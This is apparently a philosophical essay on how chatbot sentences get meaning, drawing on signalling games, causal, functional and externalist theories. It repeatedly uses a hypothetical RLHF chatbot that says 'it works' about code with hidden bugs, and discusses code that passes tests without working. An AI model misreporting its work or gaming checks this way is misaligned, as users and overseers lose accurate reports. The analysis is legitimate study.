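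Sentences go a step beyond signals because their meanings depend on the meanings of their parts. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) reports that players who learn by standard reinforcement can coordinate on messages with several parts but don't retain the partial information each part carries. Such a player could respond correctly to "the code works" without learning anything about "works" that would help with "the printer works".

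### Measuring what a signal tells the receiver

Skyrms measures the information that a signal carries about a state by comparing how probable the state is once we know the signal with how probable it was before:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{state} \mid \text{signal})}{P(\text{state})}$$

Information is measured in bits. A signal that doubles the probability of a state carries 1 bit about it, one that halves the probability carries −1, and one that leaves it unchanged carries 0. If the signal rules the state out, the value is minus infinity. Skyrms defines a signal's informational content as the list of these values for all the states. The total amount of information is their average, weighted by each state's probability given the signal. This average is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that RLHF uses as a penalty, here with logarithms to base 2.

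Suppose the code a chatbot writes works with probability 0.6, has a hidden bug with probability 0.3, and has a visible bug with probability 0.1. A rater who can't see hidden bugs rewards the chatbot for writing "it works" whenever she sees nothing wrong. If training succeeds completely, the chatbot writes the sentence exactly when the code works or has a hidden bug, which is 90% of the time. When the sentence appears, the probability that the code works is therefore 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. An honest signal, sent only when the code works, would raise the probability to 1.

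| State of the code | Probability before the signal | After the trained "it works" | After an honest "it works" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 0.6 | 0.67 (0.15 bits) | 1 (0.74 bits) |
| Hidden bug | 0.3 | 0.33 (0.15 bits) | 0 (−∞) |
| Visible bug | 0.1 | 0 (−∞) | 0 (−∞) |

The trained sentence raises the probabilities of working code and of a hidden bug by the same factor, so working code is still twice as likely as a hidden bug. A user who spots bugs as well as the rater does, and who has already looked through the code, learns nothing from the sentence, because she already knew there was no visible bug, and that alone makes the probability that the code works 0.67. An honest signal would still give her about 0.58 bits of information.

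The chatbot's use of "it works" is perfect as measured by the rater's rewards, which treat working code and code with hidden bugs alike, so this isn't a failure of learning like the ones in Barrett's simulations. Skyrms describes a similar case in a game with three states but only two signals and two acts, where he varies the reward for each act in the middle state. If each act earns the same reward in the middle state as in the first, the best signaling code uses one signal for both states. His simulated players always found the best signaling code.

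### Does the signal mean "works" or "looks as if it works"?

Skyrms holds that a signal has propositional content, the kind a that-clause can express, when it rules out at least one state. Its content is that one of the remaining states is the actual one. By this rule, the trained "it works" means that the code either works or has a hidden bug, that is, that it has no visible bug. The chatbot's "it works" is therefore true even when the code has a hidden bug.

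Birch shows in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that no signal can be false by this rule. A false signal would have to occur in a state it rules out, but in Skyrms's sense, a signal rules out a state only if it never occurs in that state. A signal also loses its content easily under this rule. If the chatbot writes "it works" even occasionally about code with a visible bug, the sentence no longer rules out anything and so has no propositional content. RLHF would normally have this result, because the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by positive factors and never reduces one to zero.

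The difficulty is older than Skyrms's theory. The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), held that a signal carries the information that something is so only if, under the relevant background conditions, the signal makes it certain. Birch's example is a vervet monkey that gives its leopard call on seeing a cheetah, as vervets sometimes do. The monkey seems to have made a mistake, but because cheetahs also set off the call, it carries at most the information that a leopard or a cheetah is nearby, which is true. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this famous as the disjunction problem. If a sign means whatever causes it, the cause of each apparent error becomes another alternative in the sign's meaning.

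Dretske tried to explain how a sign can be wrong by proposing that only the learning period fixes what it means, so that later misuses count as mistakes. Fodor replied that a cheetah would also have set off the call if one had happened to turn up during the learning period. In the chatbot's case, such examples actually occurred during training. Three out of every ten pieces of code had hidden bugs, and the rater rewarded the chatbot each time it wrote "it works" about one of them.

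Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987 and refined in 1990, compares the causal links with each other. Cheetahs set off the leopard call only because they look like leopards. If leopards didn't set off the call, cheetahs wouldn't either, but leopards would still set it off even if cheetahs never did. The link with cheetahs therefore depends on the link with leopards and not the other way round, which Fodor called asymmetric dependence. A sign means the thing whose link the others depend on. (Fodor meant this as a theory of symbols in thought, but monkeys make it easier to follow.)

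The main objection is that we still need to know why one link depends on the other. When a person calls a cheetah a "leopard", the natural explanation is that the word means leopard and she mistakes the cheetah for one. But if the dependence comes from the meaning, it can't also explain the meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes this as a recurring problem for causal theories, whose ways of picking out the right causes threaten to "smuggle in semantic elements".

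Applied to the trained chatbot, Fodor's test favours reading "it works" as "looks as if it works". Working code and code with a hidden bug both lead to the sentence because neither shows a visible fault. If that appearance stopped leading to the sentence, both links would break, and neither seems to depend on the other. A careful programmer, by contrast, may also say "it works" about code with a hidden bug, but once she learns that such bugs are common, she starts running tests instead of relying on how code looks, because she wants to report working code. A real chatbot may well withdraw "it works" when a user shows it a failed test, which is some evidence for the reading "works". But it could have picked up that habit from human text in pretraining, and the rater's rewards in the example don't require it.

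Birch tries to make falsehood possible in another way. He proposes that a signal means what it would indicate at the nearest separating equilibrium, a stable arrangement where different states get different signals. At such an equilibrium, a chatbot would presumably say "it works" only about working code, so the signal would be false when used about code with a hidden bug. But that arrangement may not be stable under the rater's rewards. If she gives less reward for a warning about a bug she can't see, a chatbot that reported hidden bugs would do better by going back to "it works". To get "works" as the meaning, we would have to use different payoffs, such as how well the code serves its users, and Birch's theory doesn't obviously give us a reason to prefer those. He admits that his account is seriously difficult to apply to real signals.

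If we go by the rewards alone, "looks as if it works" is the better answer, or more exactly "has no bug that the rater can see". On that reading, the chatbot isn't lying when it writes the sentence about code with a hidden bug. Skyrms and Godfrey-Smith disagree about a similar case. Skyrms describes a game in which the sender uses one signal for two states. The receiver, who can't tell which state it is, picks a compromise with payoffs of 10 for the sender and 8 for herself. If she knew the state, she would pick an act with payoffs of 10 for herself and only 2 for the sender. Skyrms calls the signal a half-truth and the result universal deception. Godfrey-Smith replies that the signal means the state is one of the two, which is true, and that withholding the rest isn't deception.

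Godfrey-Smith would reserve "deception" for uses that exploit a signal sustained by its other uses, as when a male vervet gives a false alarm to hold off a rival. If all the alarm calls were false, the other monkeys would stop responding. During the chatbot's training, saying "it works" about code with a hidden bug earns the same reward as the sentence's other uses and does just as much to sustain it, so it wouldn't count as deception under this definition. That could change if we also counted the effects on users, who may stop relying on the sentence after hidden bugs have caused them enough trouble. Theories that explain content by function try to determine which of these effects matter.

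### How RLHF differs from the game

In Lewis's game the signals start with no meaning, and swapping them changes nothing. If a chatbot swapped "it works" and "it's broken", raters would mark it down because they read English. The chatbot also doesn't start from an even position. Argiento and colleagues note that if the urns begin with unequal numbers of balls, the players still arrive at a perfect code, but the two codes are no longer equally likely. Pretraining is like filling the urns with balls from millions of earlier games that other people played, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model makes the result harder to overturn. The urn experiments therefore show that rewards can create meaning where there was none, but in RLHF the sentences already have meanings, which could explain why raters reward one and not another.

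In the game, both players learn, and the code results from the adjustments they both make. In RLHF, a rater's choice changes the model but does little to change how she understands English. Argiento and colleagues mention a simpler procedure in which the sender picks a code and never deviates from it, and the receiver eventually conforms. RLHF is closer to that, except that the sender, the model, has to conform to the receiver.

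The payoffs aren't shared in the same way either. When Lewis's receiver acts wrongly, she loses and the sender gets no reinforcement. In the hidden-bug case, the model gets its reward as soon as the rater is satisfied. The person who later runs the code and finds the bug is usually someone else, and her loss doesn't affect the model unless the developers hear about it and use it in training.

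## Meaning from internal structure and trained function

The proposals so far explain the meaning of "it works" by things visible from outside the chatbot: when it writes the words, how readers respond, and which uses earned a reward. Other philosophers and computer scientists look inside the model. Their simplest proposal is that an internal state gets its meaning from its relations to the model's other internal states.

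### Relations among internal states

According to conceptual role semantics, a word's meaning depends on the inferences and expectations connected with it. Someone who understands "works", said of a program, will infer that the program doesn't crash as soon as it starts, and will expect it to pass a reasonable test. The word's conceptual role is the whole pattern of such connections. On this view, anyone or anything whose states are connected in that pattern means "works" by the word.

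In 2022 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill applied this idea to language models. They argued that we can't infer meaning from the training objective, because knowing what training adjusts doesn't show us how the resulting internal states relate to each other. If they are right, "it only predicts the next word" is a poor argument against meaning, and we would have to examine the states themselves.

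Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, gives a reason to expect word prediction to produce such relations. Most models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text, so they have to predict the rest without looking it up. To predict well across texts as different as sonnets and physics textbooks, they need to capture how concepts are connected. Søgaard calls the result a world model if it covers a good share of everyday concepts and we can recognise many of its relations, such as that a car is a kind of vehicle.

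The usual objection is that relations among states don't determine what any of the states is about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply it even to the word "and" in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). "And" looks like the easiest case because it doesn't stand for anything in the world. Its conceptual role consists of two rules. We may infer "A and B" from A and B separately, and we may infer either part from "A and B". An AND-gate in an electrical circuit has the same structure, since its output is high only when both inputs are high, but nothing in the circuit means "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B already mean something that can be true or false. The gate's pattern also fits "or" as well as it fits "and", because if we let low voltage stand for "true", the same gate gives "true" whenever at least one input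 is true.

A language model has much more structure than a logic gate, so far fewer interpretations fit it. That structure may be enough to fix the meaning of "and", provided the sentences that "and" joins have content. It helps less with "works", because even a rich structure connects the word only to other words, such as "crashes" and "test", and not to any program. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared this problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which defines every word only with other Chinese words.

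Søgaard distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations among expressions, from referential semantics, which concerns what expressions are about. He also distinguishes plain language models, which are only pretrained, from chatbots trained on human feedback. He finds five positions in the literature and adds his own.

| Position | Plain language models have | Chatbots trained on feedback have |
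|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | Patterns of words | The same |
| Inference only | Relations among meanings | The same |
| Reference through structure | Those relations, and reference because internal structure matches the world | The same |
| Reference through communication | Those relations, and reference because their words come from people who used them to refer | The same |
| Reference through feedback | Relations among meanings | Those relations, and reference because of the feedback |
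| Søgaard's own | Those relations, and reference from both structure and communication | The same |

Piantadosi and Hill hold the "inference only" position. Søgaard suspects that many who say "syntax only" would accept it too if pressed, because it is hard to deny that current models draw good inferences about unseen text.

### Structure that matches the world

To get from inference to reference, Søgaard relies on evidence that relations inside a model resemble relations outside it. A model turns its input into vectors, long lists of numbers that researchers picture as points in a space with many dimensions. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reviews several comparisons between such spaces and the world.

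Abdou and colleagues (2021) took colour words such as "violet" and "olive" and compared the distances between their internal representations in three language models with the distances between the colours on a standard scale of perceived colour. The match was modest but better than chance, even though the models had learned only from text. Gurnee and Tegmark used a linear probe, a simple program trained to recover facts from a model's internal states, on the states produced by the names of places and events. The probe recovered locations and dates fairly well, and the events lay in roughly chronological order along one direction of the space.

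Søgaard adds that researchers have matched the spaces for two languages closely enough to extract a bilingual dictionary without translated examples. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only inferential relations. But the match shows only that the two spaces share a structure, presumably because writers in both languages describe much the same world. Søgaard claims only that models have what he calls weak reference, meaning reference to some representation of the world, such as a set of images or measurements of brain activity.

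Structure is also easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that if we may choose the relations freely, we can find any structure we like in any collection with enough members. Søgaard replies that researchers don't choose freely here, because the measure of distance between vectors is fixed in advance. This answers the charge that the matches are trivial. But Williams suggests that the models may have captured only the statistics of colour words. People write about turquoise in much the same contexts as blue, so these statistics resemble the colours themselves. A model that captured only these statistics would match the colours as a side effect.

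Williams, following the British philosopher Nicholas Shea, sets two more conditions for a structure to represent something. First, later processing in the system must respond to the structure. If neurons differed slightly in hue, and the hues happened to mirror relations among things in the world, they wouldn't represent those relations, because nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. Second, the match with the world must help explain why the system succeeds at what it does. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that wouldn't help explain why the frog's behaviour succeeds.

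Some evidence suggests that models respond to these structures. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) examined how models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" At certain layers, the model adds a vector that changes a state leading to "Poland" into one leading to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector to the state for China, the model tended to answer "Beijing". In 37% of cases the intervention had no effect.

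It is harder to show that the match with the world explains a model's success. Chen and colleagues (2023) pushed a model's states for city names away from the positions that fitted the cities' real coordinates, and the model became much worse at naming the country each city is in. Williams objects that they tested only the match with geography. A better experiment would vary the match with geography and the match with word statistics separately. This is possible because the two sometimes differ. In ordinary text, for example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".

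Even this experiment would require us to decide what counts as success. "Canberra" is a success if the model's task is to give true answers, but "Sydney" may be one if its task is to produce the most likely next word. We can't determine the model's task by examining its internal states.

### What a function is

Philosophers of biology face a similar question when they explain why a heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise. The most common explanation is that hearts still exist because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood, whereas the noise didn't help them survive. A function in this sense is an effect that explains why a thing of that kind has persisted. A damaged heart that can't pump still has that function, which is why we can say it has failed.

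The American philosopher Ruth Millikan used this idea in 1984 to explain how a representation can be false. Suppose a signal in a frog's brain makes its tongue snap. The mechanisms that use this signal survived because they did their job on past occasions, and Millikan bases the signal's meaning on what had to be true on those occasions for them to succeed. Snapping helped frogs survive when there was food in front of them, so the signal means roughly "food there". If the frog snaps at a lead pellet, the signal is false. Swallowing pellets never helped a frog survive, so the signal doesn't mean "food or pellet", and Millikan's account avoids the disjunction problem.

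Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) extends the idea to shorter histories. As Williams summarises it, natural selection, learning from feedback, and a behaviour's contribution to an individual's survival can each stabilise that behaviour. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to make the behaviour persist. A state represents something in the world when it correlates with that thing, or belongs to a structure that matches it, and the system's use of that relation explains the system's success. This repairs the structural account because the system's history, which for a chatbot is its training, determines which of the many available matches matter.

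In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) make this argument for language models. They ask whether a model's vectors can have meaning that doesn't depend on someone interpreting them. To have such meaning, the vectors must carry information about the world. The authors think they do, because people who had interacted with the world wrote the training text. Similarly, most people have only heard or read about enriched uranium, but their thoughts are still about it.

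The vectors must also have the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token, and text alone determines whether the model succeeds. Ultimate functions are the further things the model achieves by producing tokens, and these can depend on the world. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers only on how true they are, and developers train the model to make the preferred answers more probable. Internal states that help the model produce truer answers then persist because of their relation to the facts. These states acquire the function of tracking those facts, and they give meaning to the sentences they cause.

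Coelho Mollo and Millière have since revised the paper. The 2023 version relied mainly on RLHF and, more tentatively, on tasks set in a prompt, such as a request for a truthful answer. It offered pretraining only as a speculative source of functions in narrow domains like board games. The revision, which cites work from 2025, explicitly treats training as a process of selection. It gives separate arguments for pretraining and feedback, and no longer has a separate one for prompts. Søgaard lists the paper under "reference through feedback", a label that never fit exactly and fits the revision less well.

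One of their examples for pretraining is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. It developed internal states that track the position on the board, presumably because tracking it is the most efficient way to predict the next legal move. Predicting tokens may therefore have given the model the further function of keeping track of a small world. Something similar might happen with code, since a model that could tell whether a program runs would be better at predicting whether error messages or thanks follow it in an online forum.

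### What pretraining and feedback stabilise

Williams sees a sharper difference between the two stages. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model that went on answering "Warsaw" would be giving a false answer, but still the most probable one. Pretraining would not correct it, because the prediction error depends on what people write. Williams concludes that pretraining stabilises the production of probable words. A pretrained model could still use a map of the real world to produce them. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, it might start from the true capital and then change it to a wrong one, but it would succeed only if its answer matched the writer's.

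Williams argues that RLHF is different because human raters judge answers by their content. When they mark down a false or incoherent answer, the model becomes less likely to produce it partly because the answer is false or incoherent. A model trained this way can therefore have the task of giving semantically appropriate answers, including true ones.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe the same training quite differently, writing that "from start to finish" LLMs "are trained to predict tokens". This is true of fine-tuning on examples but not of RLHF, where the model gets a reward for an answer it wrote and has no existing text to match. Their description fits better where training ends with distillation, as it does for DeepSeek-V4. A functional theorist can reply that copies inherit functions, just as a heart has the function of pumping because it descends from hearts that pumped. The distilled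 model likewise copies dispositions that rewards stabilised in the models it learned from.

Grindrod doubts that a relatively marginal procedure such as preference training could give a model's outputs meaning, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having meaning, since simple animals can have states that represent things and a sophisticated system might have none. This seems right as far as it goes, but it has the strange result that a pretrained model's fluent answer to a question about Warsaw may not be about Warsaw until the model has gone through a fairly brief final stage of training.

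Søgaard's objection is more troublesome. A pretrained model could already perform so well that training on feedback changes none of its parameters. If feedback supplies reference, the words of the resulting chatbot refer to things and those of the original model don't, though the two models are identical. If people then copied both models and shared them online, the words of only some copies would refer, and nobody could tell which by examining the copies, which Søgaard finds absurd.

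Functional theorists have some defence. Natural selection can maintain a trait without changing it, by removing variants that do worse. Feedback might likewise maintain a model's answers when it leaves the model unchanged because those answers already score well. Functional theorists also generally accept that identical things can have different functions if their histories differ. But this defence has a serious drawback, as Stevenson's revised account did. Engineers with every number in the model would still need its training records to know what its states represented.

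### The frog and the hidden bug

Coelho Mollo and Millière's imaginary judges rank answers only by truth. Real raters have only their own beliefs about what is true, and other preferences also affect their rankings. If most raters thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, their rankings would train the model to say "Sydney" as effectively as better-informed raters would train it to say "Canberra".

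Williams's term "semantically appropriate" covers truth as well as relevance and coherence. Raters can tell whether an answer is relevant and coherent by reading it, but they usually need to know or check something else to tell whether it is true. His argument is therefore stronger for relevance and coherence than for truth.

When the rater can't see hidden bugs, a third of the uses of "it works" that she rewards are about broken code, and each of these does as much to stabilise the sentence as a use about working code. Snapping at pellets didn't sustain the wild frog's habit in this way, because pellets didn't feed it. The model is more like a laboratory frog whose keeper gives it a worm every time it snaps at something small and dark. Snapping at pellets would sustain that frog's habit as well as snapping at flies, so Millikan's reason for calling the pellet a mistake would no longer apply.

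The meaning of the chatbot's sentence comes from the condition that had to hold for raters to approve of such sentences in training. Approval is what all the rewarded uses have in common, but it only explains why the habit lasts, so the sentence doesn't mean "you will approve of this answer". Reproduction plays the same part in evolution. All the successful snaps of the wild frog's ancestors contributed to their having descendants, but nobody thinks the signal in the frog's brain means "descendants ahead". For the chatbot, the condition is that the code works if the rater runs it, but only that she can find nothing wrong with it if she just reads it.

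Developers often ask raters to judge how helpful an answer is, and the same reasoning applies. Suppose raters call an answer helpful when they feel it has solved the problem. Then a model can get good ratings for saying "it works" about broken code, as long as the bug doesn't show. If raters wait until the program has run for a week, the claim can't keep getting good ratings unless the code works. The ratings therefore depend on how raters check the answer, whatever word the instructions use.

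Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose the rater runs the code one time in five and notices any bug when they do. "It works" earns a reward every time the code works and four times out of five when it has a hidden bug. Feedback has selected somewhat for working code, and more strongly for code that looks right.

### Which effect counts

One way to choose between the two is to ask what the designers wanted. Søgaard notes that "proper function" is ambiguous for language models. An artefact's function is usually what someone designed it for, while a biological trait's function depends on selection. Language models have both a designer and a history of selection. A badly made smoke alarm that has never detected smoke still has the function of detecting it. By the same reasoning, if a company trains its chatbot to give honest reports, "it works" has the function of reporting that the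 code works. The sentence is then false about code with a hidden bug, however careless the raters were.

This agrees with how most users would read the sentence. But the meaning now comes from what people at the company had in mind, and the rewards only affect how often the chatbot gets it right. The causal history that RLHF was supposed to supply no longer helps determine the meaning. Companies also want both accurate reports and satisfied customers, and a confident sentence about code with a hidden bug may satisfy the customer, at least until they find the bug, without being accurate.

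Shea's theory also bases meaning on history, specifically on the effect that best explains why a behaviour persisted. Frogs kept snapping at small dark things because many were food, so nourishment explains the habit better than colour does. If the rater only reads the code, the best explanation is that the code had no visible bug, so "it works" means the same as it did under Skyrms's rule. If the rater always runs the code, "it works" means that the code works.

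Philosophers disagree about the best explanation even for the wild frog. Karen Neander held that the frog's signal represents something small, dark and moving, because its visual system has the function of detecting such things. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. Frances Egan, as Søgaard reports, objects that Shea's choice of explanation depends on pragmatic considerations such as simplicity, which shouldn't determine content in a theory that is meant to find it in nature. Her worry also applies to the rater who runs one program in five. It is simpler to say that the rater rewarded working code, with some errors, but more accurate to say that she rewarded whatever passed the check she happened to make. These explanations give "it works" different meanings, and we seem to be choosing between them by taste.

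One can also accept that history leaves the meaning partly unsettled. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in a footnote that the traditional worries about determinate content are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. This is reasonable for the frog, since we can explain its behaviour equally well whether the signal means "food" or "small dark thing". For the chatbot, it implies that "it works" is true of working code and false of visibly broken code on either reading, but that its function doesn't determine whether it is true of code with a hidden bug. Yet when the code has a hidden bug, a user wants to know whether the chatbot told her something false. If we answer that it did because "works" means works in English, we are relying on the language community rather than on the function that training gave the words.

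### Whether automatic checks do better

An automatic check removes some of this uncertainty. A program that runs the code against tests applies the same rule every time, unaffected by fatigue or a confident tone, and its reward depends on what the code does, not on anyone's opinion. The judging model in SWE-Critix was rewarded for matching the test results, so its YES has the fairly clear function of indicating that the code passes.

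Code can pass the tests without working, though. A program that gives the right answers only for the test inputs would earn the reward and stabilise YES as much as a proper repair would. Such programs are like the pellets that the keeper rewarded, and the check has changed only which programs are in that position. On Shea's theory, YES from a model trained on a single fixed set of tests would mean that the code passes those tests.

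Training on thousands of problems with different tests can narrow the gap. Passing any particular test then explains only a few of the rewards, while doing what the problem asked for explains far more of them, so there is a better case for saying that YES means "the code works". The case fails wherever all the tests omit the same requirement. If none of them measures how the program handles a very large file, the rewards can't give YES the function of reporting that the program can handle one.

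Human raters can notice faults that automatic checks miss because nobody thought to test for them. They can also judge claims that no test covers, such as whether an explanation is clear. Automatic checks give sentences a more definite function, but they apply to a narrower range of sentences, and that function may differ from the ordinary meaning of the words.

A sentence's function also depends on what training rewards. When developers train a coding model by running its code, the reward usually depends only on the code, not on whether the model's closing statement about it is true. The model may then keep writing "I checked the code, and it works" only because that sentence accompanied good code, much as the heart's thumping noise persists because it accompanies pumping. To give the sentence its own function, developers would have to reward it for being true, for example by comparing "I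 checked" with a record of the commands the system ran.

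## Meaning inherited from the language community

English speakers settled what "works" means long before anyone trained a chatbot. On the inheritance view, the word keeps that meaning in a chatbot's reply because the chatbot took it over from the people who wrote its training text. If so, "It works" is false when said of code with a hidden bug, whatever the raters rewarded, and a reader needs only English to understand the sentence. But defenders of this view have to explain what taking over a word involves, and whether a program that may have no intentions can do it.

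### Kripke's chain

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known account of how speakers pick up names from one another, in lectures published as *Naming and Necessity* (1980). He argued against the idea that a name refers to whoever fits the description its user has in mind. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it passes from speaker to speaker along a chain. A man who has overheard the name "Feynman" may know only that Feynman is a famous physicist, which is also true of Murray Gell-Mann. He still refers to Feynman when he uses the name, because the chain of speakers he got it from leads back to Feynman.

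Hilary Putnam made a similar point about common nouns. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she has said something false. Her word refers to beeches because her community has used it for beeches and partly, Putnam thought, because she defers to people who can tell the trees apart. Philosophers call such theories externalist, since they make reference depend partly on facts the speaker may not know.

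Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to language models using two cases. In the first, ants crawling through the sand at a picnic happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something about the mathematician Peano, even though he is wrong because Kurt Gödel proved it.

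Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference. He has seen Peano's name only in a one-sentence article that made the same mistake, so his one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, not Peano. If such beliefs determined what a name refers to, "Peano" in his message would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the word's history in Luke's community connects his use of it with Peano.

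Now suppose a model trained on that article produces the sentence. A familiar argument against reference is that models receive only strings of symbols, whose form doesn't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in the training text have histories of use. Those histories lead back to Peano whether or not the model has access to them, and Luke had no access either. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that the model's word refers, which depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community in the relevant sense. Their only evidence that it does is that it uses language in fairly ordinary ways.

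### What a borrower has to do

Kripke saw that repeating a name one has heard isn't enough to refer to its original bearer. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Kripke therefore suggested that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that this makes an intention part of every link in the chain through which a name is passed on. Kripke's picture had seemed to support the view that language models' words refer, but this requirement would seem to exclude the models.

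Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention required may be very slight. Children refer to things successfully without ever thinking about reference or speech communities, so at most they need an implicit tendency to follow how other people use words. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have such a tendency.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states and argues that they can refer without them. He thinks the purpose of Kripke's condition is to ensure continuity between earlier uses of a name and the borrower's own. People ensure it by intending, when they learn a name, to use it as others do. They then use the name more or less automatically, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently. In a model, pretraining ensures continuity by adjusting the model to use words as the writers of the training text used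 them. A model without intentions also can't break this continuity by deciding to use a name differently, as a person does when naming an aardvark Napoleon.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, thinks Koch has overlooked the most plausible condition, an intention that may be implicit. If a woman who had been talking about Obama told us that she hadn't intended to refer to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she had referred to him, even though she had no plan to use the name in a new way. This counts against Koch's rule for people, but less against his claim about models, which assumes only that something other than an intention can keep the use of a name continuous.

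Green's own argument starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a language, in a way that responds to its grammar. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it is Swahili for "the dog barks", and the words would keep their meaning as long as he treated "mbwa" as a noun and "anabweka" as a verb. This is how people can say something true without knowing what they are saying. Dust that settled in the shape of the same sentence would contain no words, because grammar didn't influence where it fell. There is strong evidence that language models respond to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meaning. On this view, a name in a chatbot's reply refers to its bearer, but Green doesn't claim that the chatbot refers to anyone, understands the name or asserts anything with it.

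This argument covers more of the language than Koch's, which applies to names and to words for kinds of thing, such as "gold" and "money". Koch's doesn't cover the "and" in "I checked the code, and it works", because "and" doesn't refer to anything. But sensitivity to grammar can't be what makes a sentence Swahili, because another language could have the same words and grammar but use "mbwa" for cats. Only the history of Green's use would then determine which language he had spoken. His argument seems to need something like Kripke's chain after all.

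Ostertag also objects that history alone doesn't determine reference even for people. "Water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, but every chain of uses that leads back to H₂O also leads back to oxygen, because all H₂O contains oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't obviously help, since what a chemist means by "water" depends on whether she is warming a flask or measuring isotopes.

Ostertag is right that a bare causal chain isn't enough. But this is a difficulty about how "water" got its reference, which Koch separates from how later users take the reference over. Something, perhaps the interests of the people who used the word, must have made it stand for the liquid and not for one of its ingredients before anyone built a language model. A model can inherit that reference without repeating the process that fixed it. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models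 could have the right intentions, or if reference didn't require deference to the community. So the remaining dispute is whether each new borrower needs an intention of its own.

Grindrod prefers theories of language to theories of mind here, and uses two that require less of the borrower. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the British philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished between the producers of a naming practice, who know the person named, and its consumers, who rely on the producers. A model could be a consumer of the name "Peano", like nearly everyone alive today. Millikan's theory of function, applied to words, treats each use of a word as a copy of earlier uses. People keep copying "works" because it helps speakers tell hearers that something works, and a chatbot's copy inherits that function as other copies do. This function belongs to the English word and can differ from the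 function that rewards give to a state inside the model. So "it works" can mean that the code works even if the internal state that produces the phrase was selected in training for detecting code with no visible bug.

### Convention without a mind

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, deny that meaning requires an intention from anyone, human or machine, on the occasion of use. They present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: that chatbots' outputs are meaningful, that outputs are meaningful only if their producer has communicative intentions, and that chatbots have no such intentions. Sceptics reject the first claim. Cappelen and Dever, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), reject the third. They hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs and desires, and that philosophers have modelled their theories of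 language and mind too closely on human beings and should rebuild them to allow for such agents. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention would be in a system like ChatGPT. They reject the second claim instead, keeping the ordinary notion of a mind and taking no position on whether chatbots have one.

Their evidence comes from cases in which people say something they didn't intend to say. A man who intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has said something false. He would lose the point in a quiz, although he never intended to say "rats". In another case, a doctor means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends the message to a nurse. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, she can fairly claim to have followed his instructions, and it would be strange to tell her that the message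 had no meaning.

If intentions don't determine which word someone has produced, Stone and Stojnić suggest that the process of speech production does. A concept activates several entries in the speaker's mental dictionary, and the speaker produces the most active one, which is how "tennis bat" can come out in place of "tennis racket". That entry determines the word, and it belongs to that word because a chain of learning connects it with the word's first use. English has two words spelled "racket", one for sports equipment, which goes back through French to Arabic, and one for a noise, which began as an imitation of the sound. In a trained language model, the internal state for "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" differs from the state for "racket" near "din" and "banging", so there is a fact about which of the two words the model has produced. Mandelkern and Linzen make the same point about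 "kiwi", the fruit and the bird.

This also gives Stone and Stojnić a reply about the aardvark. They hold that its name is a new word that sounds like the emperor's, just as the two "rackets" sound alike. "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about the emperor in its first half and the aardvark in its second. So the owner has introduced a new word rather than changed the meaning of an old one, and we don't need an intention to explain why other people's uses of the old one keep their meaning. A follower of Kripke can still ask what made the aardvark's name a new word if its owner's decision didn't. Stone and Stojnić answer that the circumstances of the naming and the conversational rules for introducing names did. That may be right, but it is more controversial than their claim about slips of the tongue.

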